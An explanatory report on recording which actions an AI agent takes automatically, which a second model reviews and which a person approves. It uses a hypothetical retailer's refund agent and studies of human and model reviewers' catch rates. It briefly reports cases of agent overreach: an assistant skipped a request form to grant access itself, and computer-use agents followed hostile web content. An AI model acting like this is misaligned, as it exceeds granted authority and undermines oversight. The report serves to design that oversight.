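# Documenting which actions an AI agent takes automatically and which a person reviews

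## Automatic, machine-reviewed and human-reviewed actions

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal a person has set. Examples include coding assistants that edit and run programs, and customer-service systems that can look up an order and change it. This definition is close to the one in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies deploying agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), though IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on the definition. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to use, whether or not it built the agent. It must decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may not take at all. A permission record is the document or file that states those decisions and their conditions for each kind of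 action.

Agents act through tool calls. Each tool call is a request to act on another system, such as by sending an email, running a command or changing a database entry. The model only produces the request, and other software carries it out, so a deployer can add a check before the request is carried out.

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service agent on its website. The agent reads orders, answers customers, changes delivery addresses and issues about 10,000 refunds a month. When a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order with one tool call, refunds £35 to her card with another and writes a reply.

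If the retailer had installed a chatbot instead, it could have told the customer that the shop owed her £35, but an employee would still have had to send the money and might have noticed that the order was two years old. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often do harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can do harm directly. A person usually had to act on a chatbot's answer before it had consequences, and nobody had to document that step because the product worked no other way. An agent can act without a person, so human review happens only if somebody decides to include it.

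### What the agent can do and how far it decides alone

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy, two things that people tend to confuse. The action space is the full range of actions the agent can take, which its tools and its permissions on those tools determine. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved.

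IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent. The first can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open them. The second can search and read every file on its own but cannot change anything or reach outside systems. The third can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step or the agent must follow a fixed procedure. The fourth browses, writes code, tests it and releases it on its own. The second agent has more autonomy than the third but can do far less damage.

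*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. The agent may run unsupervised in the background all day, which makes it highly autonomous, but it can do almost nothing. For the retailer, raising the payment system's limit on each refund the agent issues from £50 to £500 widens the agent's action space, while dropping the rule that an employee approves refunds raises its autonomy. Readers need a record of both changes to know how large a refund the agent can issue and whether an employee has to approve it.

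An agent's job description is a poor guide to the actions it can take. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a workplace assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself within seconds.

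### Five roles for the user

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operating undersea equipment. It takes its own five-level scale from Feng and colleagues. Each level is named after the role left to the user.

Feng and colleagues compare five user roles, keeping the model, the tools and the task the same. The task is to write a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* does the planning and research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request. A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over any part at any time. A *consultant* gives opinions and preferences when the agent asks for them and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take control directly. An *approver* hears from the agent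 only when the agent is blocked, for example by a login screen or a consequential step that needs a signature. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The scale supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision and does not simply follow from how capable the model is. But a single level cannot adequately describe a whole product, because a person's role can change from one action to the next. The retailer's employee is an observer while the agent reads orders, but becomes an approver seconds later if the agent must ask before paying. Staufer and colleagues note that a real product, ChatGPT's agent, also ranges over several levels and asks for approval at checkout. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security teams, recommends setting autonomy separately for each kind of action. In its example, an agent that removes phishing messages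 can safely read every mailbox in the company, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message.

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. This limit is useful to know, but it does not show which actions fall just below it.

The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. For Feng and colleagues, the user is a consultant at level 3. On a scale reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the AI is an equal collaborator at level 3. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), level A3 means that the agent carries out consequential actions by itself within set bounds. Feng and colleagues also define the "user" as whoever or whatever issued the initial request, which may be another AI agent, so an "approver" on their scale is not necessarily a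 person.

### Five treatments of an action

A permission record therefore needs a label for each kind of action, showing what happens before that action runs. Five labels are enough, and the table applies all of them to the same £35 refund because the treatment is chosen rather than determined by the action.

| Treatment | What happens before the action runs | The £35 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Nobody and nothing checks this particular action | The money goes out at once |
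| Automatic with later review | No check beforehand; a person inspects the action, or a sample of such actions, afterwards | The money goes out, and a supervisor may look at it next week |
| Machine-reviewed | Another AI model or program judges this action and may block it | A second model reads the order and the conversation, then lets the refund through or stops it |
| Human-reviewed | The action waits until a person approves it | The refund sits in a queue until an employee approves it |
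| Forbidden | The agent may not take the action | The agent passes the customer to an employee |

One agent can use several of these arrangements. IMDA describes an agent that Dayos, a company that automates business software, runs on its internal IT help desk. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets itself, mostly password resets and access requests, and a reviewer checks a cross-section of them every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault, proposes a fix and waits for an engineer to approve it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

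IMDA describes the first group of tickets as fully automated, although the employee who raised the ticket confirms what the agent proposes. The description is fair, since an employee who wants her password reset is not checking the agent's work for the company. Similarly, a customer who confirms a refund is not reviewing it for the retailer. In the retailer's record, "human-reviewed" has to mean that an employee approved the refund, and the record should list which employees can give that approval.

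An approval can also cover later actions. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, reads files without asking and requires approval to edit them, but one approval covers edits for the rest of the session. For shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, an approval is permanent for that project or command, though CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. Once a person has approved the first edit, later edits in the session are automatic, so a settings page that lists all edits under "approval required" describes the setting accurately but misleads readers about the later edits.

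Spending caps are a borderline case. Suppose the payment software passes every refund under £50 and sends the rest to an employee. A refund under the cap counts as automatic because the software only sorts refunds by amount and doesn't check whether the customer deserves one. A fraud-scoring program that evaluates each refund and can stop it counts as machine review, even if it contains no AI model.

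A "forbidden" action may be one that access controls prevent the agent from taking, or one that the agent has only been instructed not to take. Access controls are much stronger, and IMDA prefers them to instructions. For example, an agent that has been told not to issue refunds can still issue them unless the payment system rejects all its refund requests.

### When a model does the approving

Many descriptions of agents still divide actions into those the agent takes automatically and those a person reviews. This division fitted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, until April 2026. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, users until then chose between a default mode that stopped often for approval and a full-access mode that removed both the stops and the oversight.

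In the default mode, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands. It has to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. Auto-review, the third option, keeps the same sandbox but sends these requests to a separate AI agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewing agent sees a condensed transcript and the exact action proposed, then approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex has to find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user.

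Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 to run without review. The other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer path, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI warns that the proportions will vary with the task and the sandbox.

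The labels "automatic" and "human-reviewed" don't adequately describe those 720 actions. "Human-reviewed" is false for 717 of them, because no person was involved, and "automatic" hides the fact that a machine reviewed all 720 and blocked seven. In manual mode, all 720 would have waited for a person. One setting therefore moved the whole group from human review to machine review without changing what Codex may do, and a record that listed only permissions would not show this change. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also now starts most interactive sessions in an "auto mode" in which, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, a second model reviews actions "instead of you".

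The two-way split is enough for most users, who mainly care whether the agent will stop and ask them, but other people read these records too.

### Four readers of a permission record

The **user** gives the agent its task or talks to it, and wants to know what it will do without asking first. For the retailer, the user is mainly the customer in the chat window, who may not realise that saying "that's not my address any more" can trigger a change to her account.

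An **administrator**, who configures the agent for the organisation, needs to know which settings change these treatments and who can alter them. The retailer's administrator, for example, needs to know whether a shift supervisor can switch off approval for refunds. Settings can apply at several levels. In Codex, according to OpenAI, a user can write a local policy for the reviewing agent, but the company's managed settings take precedence.

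An auditor picks one of the retailer's 10,000 refunds from last month and asks who or what approved it, and on whose authority. Biometric Update shows how easily a log can omit this information. If an agent uses a shared administrator account to grant an employee access to a dashboard, the log records only the account, not who wanted the access or who, if anyone, approved it. A log entry reading "refund approved" has the same problem unless it also records whether the approval came from an employee, a second model or a spending cap.

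The last is the **person affected**, who may never have used the agent. If an impostor persuades the retailer's agent to redirect someone else's parcel, the account holder finds out only when it doesn't arrive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Securing the Leap to Autonomous AI* argues that employees in a comparable position should be able to learn what the system did, what authority it had to act, and how to challenge or reverse the result. The account holder would want to know whether anyone reviewed the change before it happened and who can correct it.

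## Listing the agent's actions and deciding who reviews each

The retailer can't answer any of these readers until it knows what its agent can do. It first lists every tool the agent can call and every permission that comes with it. It then splits the tools into separate actions, scores each one for the damage it could do, and decides how to handle it. It also decides what happens when the agent tries something that isn't on the list.

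### From tools to actions

Suppose the agent has four tools, which connect it to the order system, the customer accounts, the payment system and the chat window. Its permissions are less obvious. The agent signs in to the customer accounts with an access key that the website's developers made for themselves, so it can delete accounts as well as read and edit them, though nobody intended it to delete any. Giving the agent a key that can't delete accounts takes less effort than having a person review deletions. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the minimum access that its task requires, and the retailer should remove any unneeded access before it assigns reviews.

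Each remaining tool usually covers several kinds of action, such as reading, writing, deleting, sending or paying. For example, the agent can use the payment system to look up an old payment, refund the card the customer paid with, or refund a different card. A single entry for "payment system" would give all three the same treatment, even though a thief would be most likely to exploit refunds to a different card.

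A list of five verbs won't suit every agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, including a separate one for creating further agents. It rates drafting an email for a person as fully reversible and notifying a customer as hard to reverse.

Whether an agent needs permission to edit a file can also depend on where the file is. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, coding agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. One reason is that the agent's configuration is stored there, and editing it could change what the agent needs permission for. The retailer would face the same problem if its agent could edit the refund policy it consults before paying, so the inventory needs a separate line for edits to that policy.

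Agent builders often connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a tool's maker attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Builders have good reason to check these hints before copying them into the inventory. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) labelled 536 MCP tools by how far someone could reverse their effects, and found comparable hints for 481 of them. For 118 tools, the hints pointed to a different class from the researchers' label, and in 33 of those cases to a milder one. The labels are the researchers' own drafts, made with AI assistance, so these disagreements don't show that the 118 hints were wrong.

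The details of a call can change its effect too. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, may also run functions that alter data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class each tool by its broadest effect and use a less strict class only for narrowly defined forms of the call. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for an industrial data platform, similarly recommends assigning review by the widest effect an action can have, because the same command may change a threshold on one sensor or across a whole site.

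### Scoring each action

Who should review an action depends mostly on four properties: whether someone can undo it, how much harm it does if it is wrong, whether it reaches anyone outside the organisation, and how sensitive the data is. IMDA includes all four in its list of risk factors. Dayos, the company with the automated help desk, scored every type of ticket on severity and reversibility, and also asked whether a person could realistically review each step.

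For the retailer, the result might look like this.

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Harm if wrong | Who outside is involved | Data | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order (read) | Nothing to undo | None until the agent passes the details on | Nobody | Name, address, purchases | Automatic |
| Answer a customer (send) | No | A false promise, or a leak of someone else's details | The customer | Whatever the reply contains | Machine-reviewed |
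| Change a delivery address (write) | Until the parcel leaves | A stolen parcel | The courier | Home address | Human-reviewed |
| Refund the original card (pay) | Only if the customer pays it back | The amount of the refund | The customer and her bank | Payment details | Depends on the amount |
| Refund a different card (pay) | Rarely | The amount, probably paid to a thief | An unknown cardholder | Payment details | Forbidden |
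| Refuse a refund (send) | Yes, if the customer complains | The customer goes without money she is owed | The customer | Order history | Automatic with later review |
| Delete an account (delete) | No | Lost order history | Nobody | The whole account | Forbidden |

Refusing a refund is a decision about someone's money, but it is easy to leave off the list of actions because no money moves and the agent only writes a message.

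Reversibility is the score people are most likely to get wrong, because they take an "undo" button as proof that an action can be fully reversed. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a full restoration: somebody has recorded the earlier state, whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The retailer's address change meets all three at noon, but not at four o'clock, when the parcel is already on a van and restoring the old address in the database won't bring it back.

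Undoing an action can also cause damage. In their file experiments, the researchers had an agent edit a file and someone else edit it afterwards, then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other person's work in all eight such cases. A more careful procedure, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, preserved the later work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

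Their scale has five classes, each with a suggested treatment:

- *No effect*: the agent acts alone.
- *Restorable*: the agent acts, then notifies someone.
- *Compensable*, meaning that a further step puts things right at a known and limited cost: the agent asks, or spends from a pre-approved budget.
- *Hard to recover*, meaning that a repair needs a person or an outside process: the agent asks every time.
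- *Irreversible*: the agent never acts on its own authority.

People won't always agree on the class. Sufi later re-rated a sample of the tools, weighted towards the harder classes, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft labels and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from unstated assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it, so the retailer should write a reason next to each score, such as "reversible until dispatch", which is much more useful to the next person than "medium" alone.

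*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion and adds three that the retailer's table lacks. The first is whether a competent person has time to review an action before it must happen. If not, a person can't approve each action. The second is whether something independent of the model can check the result, as a delivery scan can check a claim that a parcel never arrived. The third is whether an adversary can influence the agent's input, which is always possible with the retailer's agent because anyone can open the chat window and write to it.

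Scoring actions one at a time also misses risks that arise when actions are combined. Looking up an order and answering a question are each harmless, but together they can give a customer's address to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi tested rules for this on recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that requires approval for writes but not reads would have paused 18 of those actions. A stricter rule, which also requires approval before an agent that has read data contacts an unapproved destination, would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it added only nine approval requests to the simple rule's 1,895. The stricter rule caught the other 11 actions only because it counts a request for a web page as a possible leak. The agents never ran under either rule, so the test shows where they would have stopped for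 approval but not whether a person would have refused.

### What the published schemes settle

The retailer still has to use the scores to decide how to handle each action. Several organisations have published rules for this step, but each set of rules leaves some decisions to the retailer.

IMDA, whose framework is guidance rather than law, names four kinds of checkpoint where a person should approve:

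- *High-stakes actions*, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability.
- *Irreversible actions*, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- *Outlier or atypical behaviour*, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- *User-defined checkpoints*, such as approval for purchases above an amount that the user has chosen.

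Read literally, the entry on irreversible actions covers every message the retailer's agent sends and all 10,000 of its monthly refunds. IMDA surely doesn't intend an employee to approve every "thanks for getting in touch" message, but it gives no amount or other test for deciding which payments and messages count as significant. The retailer can't give atypical behaviour its own row in the inventory, because it isn't a kind of action. Instead, the retailer has to define what is normal, for instance no more than two refunds per customer in a month, and add a condition that changes how an action is treated when it falls outside that definition.

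Tencent's CodeBuddy has a much more concrete scheme. Its full list of defaults, which IMDA reproduces, covers files, shell commands, web pages and external tools.

| Kind of action | Default treatment | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | No approval | Not applicable |
| Editing files | Approval | Until the session ends |
| Running shell commands | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
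| Requesting web pages | Approval | Not stated |
| Using external tools through MCP | Depends on allow, ask and deny rules | Set by the rules, with a trust check when a server first connects |

A developer can tell from this what will happen in an ordinary session. But the scheme mostly sorts actions by tool rather than by consequence, so correcting a typo and rewriting the file that controls a product's release both count as edits. Tencent leaves it to users and organisations to loosen the settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

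The written rules also have gaps. According to CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules*, a rule that forbids edits to a folder blocks the editing tools but not a shell command that runs a short program to change the same files. Only a sandbox enforced by the operating system can prevent that. The documentation is also inconsistent about which rules come first. In CodeBuddy's *Identity and Access Management*, "ask" rules take precedence over "allow" rules, but in *Permission Rules* the software checks trusted "allow" rules first and runs the command at once if one matches. An administrator who has put the same command on both lists can't tell from these pages whether the agent will ask. The meaning of "default" varies too. In the default mode of CodeBuddy's developer kit, CodeBuddy asks for confirmation of all tool operations, including reads.

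*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses three tiers. The agent takes *autonomous* actions by itself, because their risk is low and somebody can undo them. It also goes ahead with *notify* actions, which carry a medium risk, but an operator gets a message about them. For *approve* actions, where the risk is high or nobody can undo the effect, the agent has to wait until a person agrees. AWS recommends using a gateway outside the agent so that the tiers are enforced as well as documented.

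AWS gives no figures for low, medium or high risk, and its guidance is inconsistent about which actions need review. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sets a baseline that lets an agent read freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk writes, and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and external communications. Adding a note to a customer's order is a low-risk write that anyone can reverse, so it is autonomous under the three tiers but needs a reviewer under this baseline. The *notify* tier is also ambiguous, because its actions run automatically and are reviewed later only if somebody reads the notices.

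The second AWS page settles two points that the others leave open. Fixed rules should make the final decision on how risky a request is, optionally supplemented by a language model's assessment. A model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent shouldn't make that decision, because an attacker's text could cause it to misclassify the request as harmless. And where a reviewer approves a pattern of actions in advance, that approval should be revocable and cover one specific command or resource. For the retailer, a standing approval could cover "replacement kettles under £40 for orders delivered this week", but not "all replacements", which would remove the reviewer altogether.

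### Actions that no rule covers

Even with a careful inventory, the agent will eventually try an action that isn't in it. For example, the payment company may add a "partial refund" function, and the agent may find it before the retailer does.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order of checks in which the system blocks anything on the forbidden list, runs anything on the allowed list, and sends the rest to a person. IMDA is stricter and suggests denying new actions that have no approval policy. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats an unknown call as irreversible. Sending the remaining actions to a person works only if someone is there to review them. CodeBuddy refuses any action that still needs approval when the session cannot show an approval request.

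On HiveMQ's platform, a new agent executes every action immediately until somebody configures it otherwise. If an action is set to wait for a person and nobody replies within five minutes, the default response is "Continue", and the agent proceeds as if someone had approved. HiveMQ recommends changing this to "reject" for high-impact actions and using "continue" only for actions that can tolerate running without approval. This report doesn't count an action as human-reviewed if it goes ahead without a reviewer's reply, so the retailer has to choose a timeout response along with each action's treatment. Its address changes should expire if nobody approves them, and the customer should get a message saying that nothing has changed yet.

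The retailer has good reason to deny unlisted actions at first and review the denials weekly. Its customers can always reach an employee, so a wrong denial causes only a short delay. The weekly review also shows which actions to add to the inventory. But *A Two-Dimensional Framework* warns that very fine distinctions make the rules a burden to maintain, so two actions that would get the same treatment for the same reason can share a row.

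### Agents that operate a whole computer

A computer-use agent works through a screen, as a person does. It receives a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and receives another screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, lists nine basic operations, including click, scroll, type and drag. An inventory of those nine would cover every action the agent takes, but it would barely help anyone decide which actions a person should review, because the same click can open a menu or transfer all the money out of a bank account.

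OpenAI sorts actions by consequence instead. The user has to take over for the final step of changing a password and to get past a browser's security warning. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message on the user's behalf, installs software or confirms a financial transaction. Permission in the original request can be enough for the agent to upload a file or log in to a site the user asked it to visit. Typing sensitive data into a form counts as sending it, so the agent has to ask before it types, not just before it submits the form.

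Applying these categories requires a person or program to judge an action's consequence from the screen, and that judgement can be wrong. Web pages may also contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. IMDA reports that when Google and Singaporean government agencies tested computer-use agents, an agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses because hostile content told it to. Google advises developers not to use its own computer-use preview for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where serious errors can't be corrected.

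The more dependable approach is to restrict what the agent can do on the computer until its possible actions can be listed again. OpenAI recommends an allow list of sites and actions, with everything else blocked. A later version of the guide includes a sample program that lets the agent take screenshots and left-click one control on a parcel-collection page, and rejects every other operation. The program also checks the control's position again just before clicking because, as OpenAI notes, the page may have changed since the approval.

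Suppose the retailer's courier has no direct connection for software, so the agent has to book collections on the courier's website. The retailer can limit the agent to that site, let it search for a tracking number and fill in the booking form, and have an employee press the button that pays. It should avoid giving the agent a general scripting tool. OpenAI now recommends that agents using its GPT-6 Astra model write code to operate the interface, and a single call can run a script with many clicks and loops. A person who approves the script approves all of them at once, so the inventory has to score "run a script" by everything the script could reach.

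### When a review is worth its cost

The retailer's table still has a gap: refunds to the original card, where the treatment depends on the amount. A short calculation can fill it. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes through.
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops.
- *r* is the cost of one review.

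Without review, the retailer loses p × L on an average refund. A reviewer prevents a share *c* of that loss, so each review saves p × L × c and costs *r*. Review pays for itself when

**p × L × c > r**, or equivalently **L > r ÷ (p × c)**.

This illustration assumes that 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong, that an employee catches 80% of the wrong ones, and that a review takes five minutes of an employee who costs £18 an hour, so each review costs £1.50. The threshold is then 1.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) = £93.75, or about £94. Reviewing the £35 kettle refund would save 56p on average, less than the review costs, while reviewing a £150 refund would save £2.40 on average.

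If 800 of the 10,000 monthly refunds exceed the threshold, reviewing them takes about 67 hours and costs £1,200 a month. If they average £150 each, the reviews prevent £1,920 of losses, leaving the retailer £720 better off. If the other 9,200 refunds average £30 each, reviewing them would cost £13,800 and prevent only about £4,400 of losses.

The threshold depends heavily on its inputs. If employees catch 40% of wrong refunds instead of 80%, it doubles to about £188, so the retailer shouldn't rely on a catch rate that nobody has measured. The error rate may also differ between kinds of refund. If 6% of refunds for parcels that "never arrived" are wrong, their threshold is about £31, so an employee reviews a £35 claim for a missing kettle but not a £35 claim for a broken one. Reversibility affects *L*, the loss from a wrong refund. If the retailer can usually recover half the money, the loss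 is half the refund and the threshold doubles.

The formula also leaves out the cost of wrongly stopping genuine refunds. If an employee wrongly stops 2% of them, and each mistake costs £10 in complaints and extra work, every review costs about 20p more and the original threshold rises to about £106.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead has the agent escalate to a person if its chance of success falls below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds an autonomous spending limit. The book gives no method for choosing that limit, but the break-even calculation can be used to set it. The two rules conflict over irreversible actions. If the retailer counts refunds as irreversible, the book's rule sends all 10,000 to employees, which takes more than 830 hours a month at five minutes each. The amount is a better test for payments of modest size, but the book's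 rule is safer for actions where the loss isn't an amount of money.

### Losses the formula misses

A customer may have moved to escape a violent former partner, who could then open the chat window with her order number and ask where the parcel is going. The retailer can't put a sensible figure on *L* in such cases. It should instead handle them with a rule that forbids the agent to give out a full address, whatever a review would cost.

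The formula also counts only the losses of whoever applies it. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses £35 and the retailer keeps it. For the retailer, *L* is zero or even negative, so a retailer following the formula would never have a person review a refusal. The table therefore assigns refusals to later review.

Rare, very large losses are a problem for a different reason. Suppose that one refund in a million triggers a fault that pays out £1 million. Reviewing each refund for this fault would save 80p on average but costs £1.50, so under the rule nobody would review them. Yet a single such payment might close the business. The retailer also couldn't know that the chance was one in a million, since its agent would need more than eight years to issue that many refunds. A hard limit of £500 per refund in the payment system works better than a reviewer here, because it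 caps *L* whatever the value of *p*.

Small actions can add up to the same kind of loss. A fraudster who learns that £90 refunds go through unreviewed can claim 200 of them and collect £18,000. The agent might also split a £300 refund into four of £75 because smaller amounts have succeeded, perhaps without any bad intent. Each payment passes the test on its own. The 2% error rate can't be used to estimate these losses either, because it is an average over ordinary customers, and fraud and software faults produce errors at different rates.

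The retailer needs a cumulative limit, which counts what the agent has already done. On the assumed figures, refunds below the threshold come to about £9,200 a day. The retailer could let the agent pay out up to £14,000 a day without review, and up to £150 a month to any one customer. Refunds beyond either limit would wait for an employee. IMDA describes a similar limit on a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director declares a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond the authorised terms. The retailer's limits likewise belong outside the agent, in the payment system, which can add up refunds across every conversation, while the agent may see only the current one.

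## What review by a person or by another model is worth

The refund threshold of about £94 is based on the assumption that an employee stops 80% of wrong refunds. This catch rate is the hardest input to check, because an employee who approves a wrong refund leaves the same log entry as one who approves a genuine refund. Nobody seems to have published a catch rate for refund clerks, but researchers have tested people who supervise coding agents and other assistants, and most of the catch rates they found are well below 80%.

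### A test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a second model reviews actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

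Testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
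| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught few of the commands that the model missed. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and testers stopped six of them, about 5%. Having both auto mode and a tester review every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention from handling many approval requests.

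The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to people in general. Anthropic ran the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. An engineer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully, though we can't tell from the study how much more. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either reviewer stopped in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Chance is a much smaller problem, because the margin of error with this many testers is about two percentage points.

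Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

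### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic suggests that many users approve single actions reflexively. The difference doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless, and a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Still, people may find it easier to judge a whole plan than the fortieth command in a row. The retailer could therefore show an employee the complaint, the order and the proposed refund together, and ask for one decision.

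Independent surveys also find that many people don't read the requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This should help them catch obviously dangerous commands, but most of Anthropic's testers approved such commands.

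Developers who carefully review their agents' code seem about as likely as others to approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

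Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, so they show that inattention is common but not what share of bad actions reviewers catch.

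Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, did measure one, and it was much higher than Anthropic's. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. A plain description of a $25 purchase is easier to judge than a shell command, and the study took only about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue.

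The rate also varied by action. About 79% of these participants refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users might welcome. They also wrongly blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required, and the retailer would have to account for the effects of such refusals.

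Showing people fewer prompts didn't solve the problem. For a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules were "ask me", and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three. Yan's study is a small single-author preprint, but it gives reason not to assume that users' own rules are strict.

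People are much better at noticing an agent's mistake when a check visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning one the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. A refund to someone who never bought the kettle is a silent defect, because the payment goes through normally.

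*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. The retailer therefore can't use employees' confidence to estimate what share of errors they catch.

### Whether experts do better

Someone who checks refunds for a living might do much better than a paid tester. The best evidence on experts comes from medicine, where researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes.

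*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggested rating beside them. The researchers made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

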